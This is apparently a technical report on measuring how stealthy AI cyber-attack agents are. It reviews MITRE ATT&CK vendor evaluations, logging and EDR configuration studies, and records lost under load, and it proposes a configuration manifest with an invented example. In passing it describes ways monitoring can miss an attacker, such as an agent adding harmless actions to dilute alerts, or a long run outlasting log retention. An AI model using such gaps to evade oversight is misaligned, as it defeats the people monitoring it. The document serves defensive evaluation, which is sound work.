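### Three claims of complete detection

In more recent rounds, vendors describe the retest as a separate run. ESET, for example, captions its screenshots from 2024 with the name of each scenario's "config change run". The distinction matters when vendors advertise their results. SecurityWeek noted that, after the 2025 round, several companies highlighted 100% detection or protection rates in particular categories.

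Sophos advertises that it detected all 90 sub-steps, 86 of them at the technique level, and discloses in a footnote that this was in the configuration-change run. Trend Micro claims 100% analytic coverage of the major attack steps "after configuration change". Cybereason claims 90 out of 90 without any configuration changes.

These 100% figures come from the vendors' own summaries. Even if all three are accurate, the percentage alone doesn't show that the test conditions differed. Cybereason's figure is for a product tested against the attack for the first time, while the Sophos and Trend Micro figures are for products whose makers had already seen the attack and could adjust for it.

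The products also drew on different sensors. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* points out that most vendors used to enter only an EDR product, but several entered a combination of modules in 2025. Trend Micro combined endpoint, network and cloud security with exposure management. Cyberani, a managed security provider, included a SIEM. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds.

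Forrester attributes much of this variation to how products group related alerts into cases rather than to how much activity they detected. An AI evaluator who measured stealth by counting alerts would therefore get a different result after changing a grouping setting. Measuring the share of the agent's actions that an alert covers is less sensitive to that setting.

The 2025 network also included unmanaged devices, which had no security agent installed. Forrester says they exposed a blind spot for many vendors. A reader could not learn of such a gap from the name of the EDR product, so an evaluator also has to list which machines had the agent.

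### What readers can learn about the settings

Prinos and Brush criticise the MITRE results for not disclosing the specific policy changes that vendors make to improve their scores. They cite *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, in which Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors.

The criticism applies to the changes, not to everything MITRE publishes. A guide by MITRE Engenuity (2022) shows readers where to find the category for each sub-step, the detection criteria, the data sources and screenshots of the product. Each vendor also has a Participant Configuration page, and readers can download the results as a JSON file.

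In 2020, Jiang noticed from Elastic's configuration page that the company had entered its analysis platform combined with Sysmon and Winlogbeat, a free tool that forwards Windows logs, instead of its own EDR. Someone who compared only detection counts would have thought the result described Elastic's endpoint product. Jiang argues that MITRE should make configuration pages more prominent.

It is less clear how much detail MITRE requires about configuration changes. The 2022 guide's description of the configuration page only repeats its earlier list of what readers can find in the results. The modifier gives the kind of change but not the setting's name or its old and new values, so a reader who learns that a detection followed a "data source" change still cannot reproduce the change.

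The vendor of ArcSight, a SIEM now owned by OpenText, supplied much of this missing detail. It entered the product in the 2020 round and later released the detection content it had used. OpenText's *MITRE ATTACK Evaluations Round 3* lists 22 Windows security events and 12 types of Sysmon event, along with command-line recording, PowerShell script block logging and several network and Linux sources. It also discloses that the vendor shortened a suppression setting from the default 24 hours to one minute.

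OpenText supplies both packages of content that ArcSight used in the evaluation, a version marked "no-optimization" for the first two days and an "optimized and recommended" version for the third. According to OpenText, the second version needed only minor changes to catch many cases that the first had missed, but it also produced more false positives. Another team can compare the two packages directly. OpenText also lists a download of events for replaying the evaluation.

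The warning about false positives is especially useful because MITRE did not count them in 2020. Its results could show the benefit of the second package but not any increase in false positives. In 2024, MITRE added background activity and began tracking false positives, according to Forrester.

Even OpenText's account leaves out some details. It gives the minimum ArcSight version the packages need but not the version used in the test, and it lists the types of Sysmon event but not the filter rules. Another team could build a similar setup from the description but couldn't be sure that it recorded the same events.

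The modifier also cannot show changes a vendor made before the first run. Exabeam, a security vendor, complains of a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product tuned for the test that customers would not receive. It says that during the 2023 round many vendors added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to their threat intelligence. Exabeam competes in this market, so its account is not independent, but a result with no configuration-change label may still come from an unusual configuration. The EDR Telemetry Project, which compares what products record, avoids such tuning by testing only default settings.

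### AVLab's test of Elastic Defend

AVLab, an independent testing foundation, instead chooses the product's settings itself, within limits. It belongs to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that aims to make tests more transparent and objective. AVLab's *Elastic Defend XDR* (2026) covers tests of Elastic's detection product on Windows machines between March and June 2026.

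AVLab's report gives the product settings for both phases of its test. Phase 1 ran in "Telemetry Only (Detect Mode)", so the product could record the attacks but not stop them. Phase 2 used default settings, and AVLab assessed both whether the attack succeeded and what a security team could see. AVLab also lists the operating systems and states that they had current security patches and that any built-in antivirus module stayed on.

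AVLab's description of the logging policy is less exact. AVLab began with default settings, "with a possible extension" of the telemetry collected. For products that need manual configuration, it chose settings that recorded as much as possible while following the manufacturer's documentation. The description does not state whether AVLab extended Elastic's telemetry, or by how much. The text also omits the agent's version number and does not reproduce the agent's policy.

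This gap makes some of the findings hard to interpret. In Phase 1, AVLab gave full marks for every action confined to a single machine. In Phase 2, it rated five of the eight scenarios "full" and three "partial". It also found that some later activity, including some data theft, was not recorded or was hard to find. The missing records could reflect a limit of the product or a setting AVLab left at its default.

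Comparing the two phases can't establish that default settings recorded less than detect mode, because the attacks were different and the product could also block attacks in Phase 2. To measure the effect of the settings, an evaluator would have to run the same attack under both.

The report also describes one attack inconsistently. In its summary, the attacker starts a program on a second machine with PsExec, an administration tool, but in the detailed table the attacker uses Windows Management Instrumentation, another way to run commands remotely. The two can leave different records, so even in a scripted test, readers need an accurate log of what the attacker did to judge whether the product recorded it.

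### Holding the defence fixed when the attacker varies

MITRE runs a scripted attack to compare products, whereas most AI tests compare attackers and so need to hold the defence fixed. Some of MITRE's practices carry over easily to AI tests, but others would spoil the comparison between attackers. MITRE wrote its rules for products, so the adaptations here are proposals based on that difference.

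AI evaluators could adopt the older detection categories almost unchanged. For each action, they would report whether the network kept no record, kept a record without an alert, or raised an alert. Like MITRE, they could also publish the evidence for each result in machine-readable form, and test detection with blocking off before measuring prevention separately.

Tests of AI agents cannot reuse the fixed list of sub-steps from endpoint security tests, because an agent decides how many actions to take. One agent might reach the goal in 40 commands and another in 400. Evaluators have to reconstruct the list from each run's transcript and state what counts as a single action. Otherwise, an agent could lower the share of its actions that raise alerts by adding many harmless ones.

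Retesting is also harder with an AI agent, because the agent may take a different route on its second attempt. When MITRE repeats a sub-step after a vendor turns on a data source, the attacker does the same thing again, so a new record is good evidence that the setting made the difference. With an AI agent, one rerun with richer logging cannot separate the effect of the logging from the effect of a change of route.

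In two of AVLab's scenarios, a language model chose the attacker's next step. One model ran locally, and the other ran through OpenAI's service. AVLab names the software and the service but not the models. If AVLab repeats these scenarios on other products, the models may choose different steps, so a difference in the results may not come from the products.

Copying the retest day is the greatest risk. Letting vendors improve their products is reasonable when a buyer wants to know what a product can do once an expert has set it up. But suppose evaluators in an AI test notice that the first agent took an action that left no record, and they turn on the missing log before testing the second. The second agent then faces a stronger defence and may look less stealthy even if it behaves the same way.

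Evaluators should therefore freeze the telemetry configuration and the detection rules before the first scored run. If a fault forces a change, they can label the affected runs with the kind of change, as MITRE does, and add the exact setting and its old and new values. They should then retest the earlier agents under the new configuration or keep the two groups of results separate.

Freezing the settings does not remove the effect of earlier tuning. Someone who has studied one model's past attacks may write rules that catch that model's attacks and miss another's. Testers should report whether the people who built the defence, or those who investigate the alerts, had seen any of the agents at work. MITRE dropped human-run monitoring services from its 2020 product round after controversy over the previous year's results, and Jiang objected that analysts who already know what the attacker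 has done can read more into the data than they otherwise would.

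## What controlled measurements show about changes in telemetry

Freezing the telemetry configuration makes a comparison between agents fair, but it does not show how their scores would differ on another network. To find that out, evaluators have to keep the attack the same and change the telemetry. A few researchers have done this with scripted attacks or generated logs. Others have measured how many records sensors lose under load, or how a security product's behaviour changes from day to day.

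One search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no test that measured an AI attacker's stealth at several logging levels, though one may exist elsewhere. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments without an AI attacker.

### One attack under two Windows logging configurations

Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*. They built SOCBED, a free simulated company network with Windows clients, Linux servers and software that imitates employees browsing the web, sending email and handling files. They then tested whether replacing the default Windows logging with a configuration based on Australian government advice would cause more steps of an attack to raise alerts. The new configuration mainly added Sysmon and verbose PowerShell logging.

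A script carried out the same nine-step espionage attack in every run, starting from the same saved machine images. The researchers ran the attack ten times under each configuration on each of two laptops, for 40 runs in total. They applied Sigma rules, a public set of detection rules, to the Windows logs and used Suricata, a network sensor, to inspect traffic. They counted a step as detected if it caused at least one alert.

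The table gives the average number of alerts per run on the second laptop.

| Attack step | Default logging | Recommended logging |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and exploit web server | 124.6 | 124.4 |
| Send email with malware | 2 | 2 |
| Open malicious attachment | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Capture screen | 0 | 0 |
| Collect cached credentials | 0 | 1 |
| Search network and download files | 0 | 0 |
| Download custom backdoor | 3 | 7 |
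| Set backdoor to start automatically | 0 | 2 |
| Run backdoor | 0 | 0 |
| **Steps detected** | **4 of 9** | **6 of 9** |

The number of detected steps was the same in every run of a given configuration, on both laptops. If each step counts as one action, the stealth score fell from 0.56 to 0.33. The total number of alerts rose by only about 5%, because the attack on the web server caused more than 120 alerts under either configuration. An evaluator who counted alerts would have seen little difference, and the undetected-run rate would have been zero under both.

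These totals understate how much the Windows logs mattered. Under default logging, the Sigma rules raised no alerts, so every alert came from the network sensor. Under recommended logging, the rules raised seven alerts in every run. The published counts imply that if the test had used only the Windows logs, the undetected-run rate would have been 100% under default logging and zero under recommended logging. The effect of a logging change therefore depends heavily on which other sensors the network has.

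Uetz and colleagues give good reasons to attribute the improvement to logging. They built the machines from code, so they could change the logging configuration and nothing else. Every type of alert from the default runs also appeared in the runs with recommended logging, and they traced the additional alerts to the new settings.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of Sysmon and PowerShell logging because the researchers changed both together. Sigma rules rely heavily on Sysmon, so a team whose rules use ordinary Windows events might gain less from installing it. Three steps raised no alert under either configuration, and the alert counts do not show whether those steps left records. The researchers discarded false alarms before counting, so the results do not show how much extra work the richer logs would create for analysts.

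Even this scripted attack did not produce identical data each time. Two types of Suricata alert occurred at different average rates on the two laptops. The researchers suspect that small differences in performance caused Suricata to drop different numbers of network packets. It reported dropping between 0.001% and 0.3% of all packets. The number of ordinary Windows events also varied between runs, although the machines started from the same images.

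### Removing records from a complete log

Researchers can also run or simulate an attack once, keep all its records and then remove some of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *APTInvestBench* to test AI investigators. They reconstructed 56 intrusions from threat reports and used software to generate 16.4 million log records, almost all of them ordinary background activity. Their main study uses ten of these intrusions.

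Before testing any investigator, they measured how many of the attacker's actions the remaining records could establish. Establishing an action is a stricter standard than visibility, which requires only one usable record of the action. A record might show that a process created a file but identify the process only by number, so an investigator would need another record to learn which program it was. Of the actions the full logs could establish, 70.1% required at least two records.

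| Records kept | Actions that the records could establish |
|---|---|
| All records | 97.3% |
| All except some background records | 97.3% |
| Endpoint records and a random half of network event groups | 94.7% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| All except records needed to establish one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Recent records only (4 to 8 hours, depending on source) | 65.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

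Endpoint records mattered most in these intrusions. Wang and colleagues report that for 25.3% of the actions, either endpoint or network records were enough on their own to establish what happened. Subtracting this overlap from the figures in the table leaves 60% of the actions that depended on endpoint records and 12% that depended on network records. The overlap helps explain why losing half the network event groups made so little difference.

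Keeping records for only a few hours had a much larger effect. The median attack lasted about 4.7 hours, but AI agents can take far longer. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. If a network kept records for eight hours and evaluators searched them only at the end, most of that run would be missing. A slow agent could then look stealthier than a fast one that took the same actions. Evaluators could avoid this problem by saving alerts that fire as the records arrive.

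Wang and colleagues next asked eleven language models to investigate the intrusions. Across all conditions, the models retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the available records could establish, but cited enough in their final reports for only 25.0%.

Removing the network records barely changed the overall result. For actions that both sets of records could establish, the share with enough cited evidence fell from 27.5% to 25.9%. However, 35.5% of the actions the models had supported with all records lost that support when the models had only endpoint records. Newly supported actions offset most of this loss. Some of this turnover may be ordinary variation, since a model can search the same records differently on a second attempt.

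The change also affected models differently. When the models had fewer records to search, GPT-5.6-Luna's share rose from 24.4% to 43.9%, while MiniMax-M3's fell. More logging could therefore improve one AI defender's results in a stealth test and worsen another's.

These percentages may not carry over to real networks. Software generated the logs, so they may be more consistent with each other than logs from real machines. The researchers measured what an investigator could establish, not whether a detection rule would have raised an alert.

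### Differences between log formats and sensors

Detail can also disappear when a SIEM converts records to a standard format. Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Beyond Collection*, measured this loss by running 50 exploits against vulnerable Linux software. They compared the raw telemetry with the fields required by three common formats: Splunk's Common Information Model (CIM), the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) and the Elastic Common Schema (ECS).

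The researchers used a language model to find 743 signs of attack in the logs and reviewed its output by hand. CIM preserved 63% of these signs, OCSF 58% and ECS 57%. They then looked for strong evidence of each stage of an attack: the break-in, the commands that followed and the connection back to the attacker. All three formats preserved strong evidence of every stage for only 10 of the 50 exploits.

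CIM thus kept more signs of attack but did not make more attacks detectable from start to finish. The break-in was the hardest stage to see because the standardised web and network logs were missing content. It was visible for 13 exploits, compared with 38 for the commands and 45 for the connection.

Holeman and colleagues counted only required fields, but all three formats allow optional ones that could fill the gaps. They also judged whether the evidence would permit detection rather than running detection rules. Their experiment shows why an evaluator should check the records that reach the SIEM as well as the settings on each machine, but not how much a stealth score would change.

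Sensors also differ in what they can record. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) lists 85 items worth monitoring, based on attack reports and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Linux Audit covers 49.4% of them, and CamFlow, another tool for recording system activity, covers 40.0%. Auditbeat, Elastic's security-focused version of the Linux audit tool, covers 75.3%. A particular attack may involve only a few of the 85 items, so these figures are not estimates of visibility.

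### Records lost under load

A correctly configured sensor can still lose records on a busy machine. *Ellipsis* (2022) tested Linux Audit on drone flight-control software running at four speeds, from 100 to 400 cycles per second. Linux Audit lost events at every speed above 100 because the buffer for events awaiting processing overflowed, even with its size set to 50K.

The losses were larger in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), which used a program that generated system calls at different rates. Sysdig, a Linux monitoring tool, dropped 31% of events on a virtual machine with one processor core and 33% on a comparable physical machine. On machines with 32 cores, it dropped more than 98%, possibly because a machine with more cores can generate events faster. Linux Audit dropped nearly all events once the program reached 1% of its top speed.

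Protecting logs against tampering can increase the loss of records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports stress tests repeated 30 times. QuickLog2, a tamper-evident logger that relies on Linux Audit's background program, lost more than 90% of records in most of the tests. eAudit is a collector designed to limit data loss, but its losses became high when the researchers added cryptographic protection to it.

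All three groups of researchers were promoting their own new logging systems and chose demanding workloads, so a typical cyber range would probably lose far fewer records. Evaluators who compare logging levels should still count lost events, because more extensive logging produces more events and is more likely to overflow a buffer. Otherwise, they could conclude that extra logging does not help when the extra records never reached the log.

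### A commercial product that behaved differently between runs

Open-source sensors can lose records, but researchers can keep their versions and settings constant. This is harder with commercial EDR products, as Prinos and Brush found. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, the automated penetration-testing tool they used as the attacker in their study.

The lab network had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, and used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access across an organisation. NodeZero attacked the network while Microsoft Defender XDR monitored it.

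Prinos and Brush were developing a way to test AI defenders. After each attack, an AI agent received the results and chose which Defender protections to change before the next attack. They tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, in four pairs of trials, with both models in each pair starting from the same baseline attack. They ran 20 penetration tests over nine days, including the four baselines and 16 later attacks.

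The study does not isolate the effect of logging. The agents could have changed the Windows audit policy, but they instead changed three protections against credential theft and remote command execution, mostly setting them to block and sometimes to log without blocking. The study is more useful as evidence about the product's records and how the product's behaviour varied.

#### Why the records could not be matched to actions

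The two rules the agents used most are attack surface reduction rules. Microsoft confirms that, for this family of rules, Defender's central search service shows only a process's first event in each hour.

Suppose a process triggers a rule at 10:05 during routine work and again at 10:40 because of the attacker, but the search service shows only the 10:05 event. An evaluator who looks for an event within a minute of the attacker's action will find nothing and may count the action as undetected. One who accepts any event within the hour may credit the rule with detecting the attacker, even though the only visible event came from routine work.

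Prinos and Brush had this difficulty with both rules. Neither rule had a recorded block within 60 seconds of a matching attacker action, and the median time differences were between 8 and 24 minutes. The rule against remote command execution produced 47 events for 66 attacker actions, a ratio of 71%, but because of the hourly limit, the rule may have caught more actions than were recorded. Defender's automatic containment events have no such limit and are timed to the second, so evaluators could match them to actions, but not the events from the two rules.

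The researchers also checked for interventions that were missing entirely from Defender's records. They found no matching block for 2 of the 15 actions that Defender appeared to have stopped. A standard 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 2% to 40%. The count of two is also uncertain. The researchers accepted any named block on the same machine within five minutes as a match, so an unrelated block could have hidden a missing record. A fault unrelated to Defender could also have stopped some of the 15 actions.

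#### How automatic containment changed

Defender can automatically restrict a user account when it detects a suspected attack. The table shows the number of these containment events in each baseline and in the last attack of each trial.

| Pair | Baseline | Last attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
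| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The researchers used the same Defender settings for every baseline, yet the number of events ranged from 2 to 991. The number rose from 111 to 991 between 18 and 20 May, before they started doing a full clean-up between runs. Stored alerts can cause Defender to treat a machine as high-risk and intervene more often, so earlier attacks may explain much of the rise.

From Pair 3 onwards, the researchers cleared old alerts, released isolated machines and reset risk scores between runs. Baseline counts were lower after that, but the large swings continued. In Pair 4, the only choice Foundation-Sec-8B made was to leave one protection switched off, which was already the default, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924.

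Stored alerts are a less likely explanation for this second rise, but other causes remain possible. The clean-up could not release restricted user accounts automatically, so some effects of earlier attacks may have persisted. NodeZero's routes and timings also varied between runs. Nearly all containment applied to the account NodeZero used to gain its first foothold, so a different starting account might have produced different results.

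Microsoft may also have changed the product during the study. The researchers had turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection to avoid one source of such changes, but new types of containment event still appeared during the nine days. The experiment cannot show whether an update introduced these events or the attacks triggered them for the first time.

In a stealth test, the size of the variation matters more than its cause. If evaluators tested one agent on Monday and another on Wednesday, they could mistake a change in Defender's behaviour for a difference between the agents. A saved copy of the operator's settings would not reveal the change, because those settings would have stayed the same.

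#### Figures that disagree

Prinos and Brush attribute 69% of the events from the credential-theft rule to a single Windows service process in one passage and 89% in another. Their counts, 38 of 55 events, support the lower figure. They give the higher figure alongside a claim that every event came from harmless activity. But the other 17 events came from other processes. Four of those processes were agents for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, but the rest included command-line tools, and it is less clear that all of their events were harmless.

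The researchers also report 16 attacks after the baselines in one place and 19 in another, but only 16 fits the total of 20. The dates are also in question, because the results list the baseline with 991 containment events under Pair 1 and the one with 111 under Pair 2. If the pairs ran in numerical order, the number of events fell from 991 to 111 instead of rising. The variation is large in either order, but it does not establish a trend.

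The study covers one lab, one EDR product and one attacking tool, and the authors' employer has a commercial interest in showing what such products miss. Other products may limit their records in different ways or vary less between runs. Evaluators would have to measure this for the product they use.

### What the EDR Telemetry Project compares

The EDR Telemetry Project compares the kinds of telemetry available from EDR products and other endpoint tools such as Sysmon, so evaluators can use it as a starting point for finding out what a product can record. Its stated aim, quoted in Magonia's *Why the EDR Telemetry Project is Misleading*, is to encourage vendors to be open about their raw telemetry so that customers can write their own detection rules.

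The comparison does not measure how well a product detects or prevents attacks, according to the project description reproduced by Kali Linux Tutorials. It also excludes add-on modules, which some vendors use to supply extra telemetry. Two products with similar results could therefore produce very different numbers of alerts during the same attack.

According to Prinos and Brush, the project carries out controlled actions and records the telemetry under each product's default settings, so its tests cannot show the effect of tuning. If a record is missing, the product may be unable to produce it, or an administrator may only need to change a setting. To tell which, testers would have to repeat the action on the same product with that setting turned on.

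Magonia objects that the project's scoring gives optional telemetry that is off by default the same weight as telemetry listed as implemented. A product could therefore earn credit for records that a default installation never produces. An evaluator who relied on the score might overestimate how much activity is logged in a test network whose builders had left those options off.

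## What a configuration manifest should contain and who should see it

A configuration manifest is a machine-readable list of the sensors, versions, settings and file hashes used in a test. It helps readers work out why an action raised no alert and gives other teams a starting point for rebuilding the same logging.

The fields below are a proposal, not an established standard. They come from vendors' documentation and from problems testers have run into. The closest published recommendation is from Prinos and Brush, who ask researchers to document the behavior of a product's automated components and any changes to its configuration.

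| Field | What to record | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Edition and full build number of each machine | Treating two machines as identical because both run "Windows Server 2025" |
| Sensors | Name, version, running state, errors and lost events | Assuming that an installed sensor was working |
| Windows audit policy | Settings in force for each host role, with related settings stored elsewhere | Taking the intended policy for the one that applied |
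| Sysmon or Linux audit rules | The rules loaded on the machine, and their hash | Assuming that an installed sensor recorded every kind of event it supports |
| EDR policy and content | Agent version, policy settings and version of the vendor's detection content | Blaming the product for a gap that its settings caused |
| EDR cloud and response state | Cloud connection, level of automatic response, open alerts and existing restrictions | Crediting the agent with stealth when the product had lost its connection |
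| Forwarding and retention | Filters, limits on repeated events, log sizes and how long records last | Treating a discarded record as one that never existed |
| Clock offset | Each machine's difference from a reference clock | Matching an alert to the wrong action, or to none |
| Detection rules | Version or hash, and which rules were on | Attributing the effect of a new rule to better logging |
| Deliberate omissions | Everything the evaluators turned off or left out, with the reason | Mistaking a design choice for a blind spot |

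A host role is the job a machine does on the network, such as file server, workstation or domain controller (the server that manages accounts). Machines in different roles often receive different settings, so one export cannot represent the whole network.

### Exporting the audit policy in force

Administrators usually set the Windows audit policy through Group Policy, which sends settings to many machines at once. A machine can receive conflicting settings from several policies. Microsoft's *Advanced security auditing FAQ* gives an example in which a policy for the whole domain turns on process-creation auditing, but a higher-priority policy for one group of machines turns it off. Machines in that group do not record event 4688. An evaluator who published only the domain policy would mislead readers about those machines, even though the published policy was genuine.

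Settings made by hand can disappear too. When Group Policy applies the detailed audit settings, it first clears the machine's existing ones.

The standard Windows settings window does not solve this problem because it shows the local policy rather than the effective settings, according to Microsoft's *AuditPol and Local Security Policy results may differ*, an article for Windows Server 2012 R2. The window also saves changes to a file that Windows applies only at the next policy refresh, so a change made shortly before a run could take effect partway through it.

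Evaluators can use auditpol, a command-line tool that reads the settings from the system itself. Microsoft's *auditpol backup* explains that the backup command saves the system audit policy, each user's audit settings and all auditing options to a CSV file. The per-user settings matter because Windows can apply different audit policies to different accounts, so an agent that switches accounts during an attack may leave different records on the same server.

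Microsoft's list of what the backup covers leaves out several settings that affect the log:

- **Command lines.** The setting that adds the full command to event 4688 is a separate registry value, as Elastic's *Audit process creation and command line* shows.
- **Files and folders.** Windows logs access to a file only if the file has a matching system access control list (SACL), which specifies the accounts and kinds of access to audit. Microsoft's *Audit File System* warns that the default lists produce no audit events. An export could show file auditing as on when the machine was recording no file access at all.
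- **PowerShell.** Each of its three forms of logging has its own setting.

Checking the SACL of every file would be impractical. Windows also lets an administrator apply one SACL to the entire file system, which is easier to describe in a manifest.

### Exporting Sysmon and Linux audit rules

Sysmon can print the configuration it is using, according to Microsoft's command reference. Evaluators should save that output, because Sysmon may not be using the file they meant to load. They should also record Sysmon's version and whether it is the built-in or the standalone edition.

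The Sysmon version matters even when the rules stay the same. Splunk warns that a new version may support event types that an older configuration file does not capture. Microsoft updates the built-in edition through Windows Update, which replaces the program without a restart and preserves the configuration. The hash of the rules could therefore stay the same even though an update had changed Sysmon itself.

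Evaluators should also describe the rules in words, because the files are easy to misread. A sample file in Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows* has a process-creation entry labeled "exclude" that lists nothing to exclude, so Sysmon records every new process.

Sysmon logs some changes to its own configuration as event 16, with the hash of any new file. TechBrunch's *Sysmon Events*, a community guide written for an older version, explains that this event appears only when someone makes the change through the Sysmon program. The configuration may therefore have changed even if the log contains no event 16, so evaluators still need a fresh export of it.

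On Linux, evaluators should save both the audit rule files and a list of the rules loaded in the running system. That list would show a rule such as SUSE's, which suppresses system-call auditing. Evaluators should also save the audit system's count of lost events.

### Describing the EDR product and deliberate omissions

An EDR entry should list the product's name, version, operating mode and condition at the start of the run. Prinos and Brush disclose that they left Defender's automatic response at its default level, full automation. Turning it off would have isolated the effect of the defending agent's choices, but the test might not have reflected how companies use the product.

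They also explain why they left out some protections. The lab's virtual machines did not meet the hardware requirements for Credential Guard, and the researchers excluded web filtering because the lab had no users browsing the web. Readers can therefore tell that these protections were missing because of the lab setup, not because Defender failed.

Before each experiment, seven automated checks tested, among other things, whether every machine was reachable and whether its Defender agent was healthy. A disconnected agent stopped the experiment, but old alerts or a raised risk score only produced a warning. A stealth test should treat old alerts and raised risk scores as faults too, because both can make Defender intervene more often. The manifest should also list any accounts that Defender is still restricting.

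Isolating a test range from the internet can disrupt an EDR product. Palmer and Chen's *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs* describes a range that has to stay off the public internet because it contains real malware. Its monitoring agents still need to send their records to Elastic's cloud service, so the firewall permits only the connections they need. Without that exception, the agents could run on every machine while no telemetry arrived.

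Deliberately turning off one detection feature can greatly affect an exercise. In *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, Garside, who writes for Elastic, describes the monitoring that the company provided for about 40 defending teams in an exercise run by the UK Ministry of Defence. Elastic set its endpoint product to detect without blocking and turned off its detection of threats in memory, which Garside says finds most of the attacking teams' implants and would have spoiled the exercise.

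The choice was reasonable for training, but anyone who calculated a stealth score from the exercise without knowing about that choice would overestimate how well the attackers could hide from the full product. The organisers also let teams use all of the product's protections towards the end. A manifest would need to record when that change happened, because alerts from before and after it are not comparable.

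### Tracking records after collection

The manifest has to cover losses between the sensor and the detection rules. Microsoft's *4612(S): Internal resources allocated for the queuing of audit messages* describes a Windows event that reports how many audit messages were discarded because a queue was full. The event most often appears when a machine generates security events faster than it can write them to disk. Windows does not produce it for every loss, so evaluators should also check the log's size and state. Windows records event 1104 when the security log becomes full, which can happen if an administrator has set the log not to overwrite old events.

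Retention limits matter most in long runs. The Ministry of Defence exercise lasted five days, and Elastic kept records for ten days. That limit would be too short for evaluators who planned to search the telemetry a month later.

Clock errors can make detected actions look undetected. Suppose a server's clock is 90 seconds slow and the evaluators accept only alerts within 60 seconds of an action. Even an immediate alert from that server would fall outside the window, so the action would look undetected. Recording the clock's offset in the manifest lets evaluators correct the times before matching them. Prinos and Brush allowed for delays and clock drift when they matched attacks to Defender's records.

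For detection rules, the manifest should identify the exact release of the rule set, not just its name, and the data each rule searched. The military exercise used Elastic's prebuilt rules, which the company updates continuously in a public repository, so two tests a week apart could both truthfully report using "Elastic's prebuilt rules" and run different logic. Elastic also limited each team's rules to that team's own records, and a mistake in such a limit could leave a correct rule with nothing to search.

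### Checking before and after every run

An export records a machine's settings at one moment. A pending policy refresh, a software update, an automated response, an AI defender or the attacking agent can change them later. Evaluators should therefore export the effective configuration from every host before the attacking agent's first action and again after its last, and store both copies where neither the agent nor the defender can reach them.

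A setting could change and then change back between two exports, so matching exports do not prove that nothing changed. Event logs can reveal some of these changes. Windows records a change to the system audit policy as event 4719 and the clearing of the security log as event 1102. Microsoft's *Appendix L* rates the first as high in potential importance and the second as medium to high. Evaluators should look for both events in the copy of the log kept outside the test machines.

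#### Using harmless test events

Settings show what a sensor should record. Evaluators can check that it does by carrying out harmless actions that should produce known records. Turner teaches command-line auditing in a similar way. Administrators run a small script and look at the events, then turn on command-line recording, run the same script and look again.

For a stealth test, the actions might include starting an ordinary Windows program with a unique marker in its command, writing to an audited folder and failing one logon with a dummy account. For each action, the evaluators would note which sensor should record it, which details the record should contain and how soon the record should reach the SIEM. A table in Palmer and Chen's guide is a useful model because it pairs each step of a lab attack with the expected record and detection rule.

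Where a record goes missing helps locate the fault. If the record is on the machine but not in the SIEM, the problem is in forwarding. If it is in neither, the sensor probably did not create it. A simple rule that raises an alert on the marker tests the rest of the path, from record to alert.

Evaluators should also try an action that the profile is not meant to record. If a record of it appears, the network was logging more than reported, and the agent faced a harder test.

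Microsoft suggests checking that Sysmon works by looking for its events in Event Viewer, the Windows log browser. This is a good first step, but it does not show that Sysmon is logging every intended type of event or that the records reach the SIEM.

Receiving a few test events from a quiet machine is weak evidence about losses when the machine is busy, so evaluators still need the counts of dropped events. TechBrunch notes that if an antivirus or EDR product blocks a file before it reaches the disk, Sysmon does not record the file's creation, so the test files should be ones that no product would block. Before the agent starts, evaluators should clear any alerts the test events caused. They should also leave those events out of the score.

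### An example manifest for one server

The manifest below describes a file server in a fictional test. Every value is invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```yaml
host: FS01
role: file server
captured: before run 14, 2026-09-21 08:50 UTC
operating_system: Windows Server 2025, build 26100.4652
audit_policy:
  process_creation: success
  logon: success and failure
  file_system: success
  full_export: fs01-audit-before.csv
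  export_sha256: 7d20...e1
command_line_in_event_4688: on
audited_folders: D:\Projects (writes and deletions, all accounts)
powershell_script_block_logging: on
security_log: 1 GB, overwrites oldest events, 0 dropped
sysmon:
  edition: built-in
  version: 15.20
  state: running, no errors
  rules_sha256: 41c9...0b
edr:
  product: ExampleEDR 7.4.2
  policy: detect only
  content_version: 2026-09-20.3
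  cloud_connection: working
  automatic_response: off
  open_alerts: 0
forwarding: all security and Sysmon events, no filters
retention: 30 days
clock_offset: 0.04 seconds
detection_rules: release 212, 640 rules on
omissions:
  - Sysmon process events (event 4688 covers these)
  - no network sensor
test_events: 5 of 5 records arrived; test alert arrived
```

The evaluators turned off Sysmon's process records on this server to avoid storing duplicates, so the SIEM's process rules depend on event 4688 in the Windows security log.

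The agent's run lasts from 09:00 to 13:00. Afterwards, the evaluators export the configuration again and repeat the test events.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Process-creation auditing | Success | No auditing |
| Command line in event 4688 | On | On |
| Sysmon rules | 41c9...0b | 41c9...0b |
| Record of the marked program starting | Arrived | Missing |
| Other test records | 4 of 4 arrived | 4 of 4 arrived |
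| Audit policy changes logged during the run | Not applicable | One, at 10:42 |

The evaluators find that a colleague moved the server into a group whose policy disables process-creation auditing. The server applied the new policy at 10:42. Command-line recording is still listed as "on", but it has no effect without process-creation auditing.

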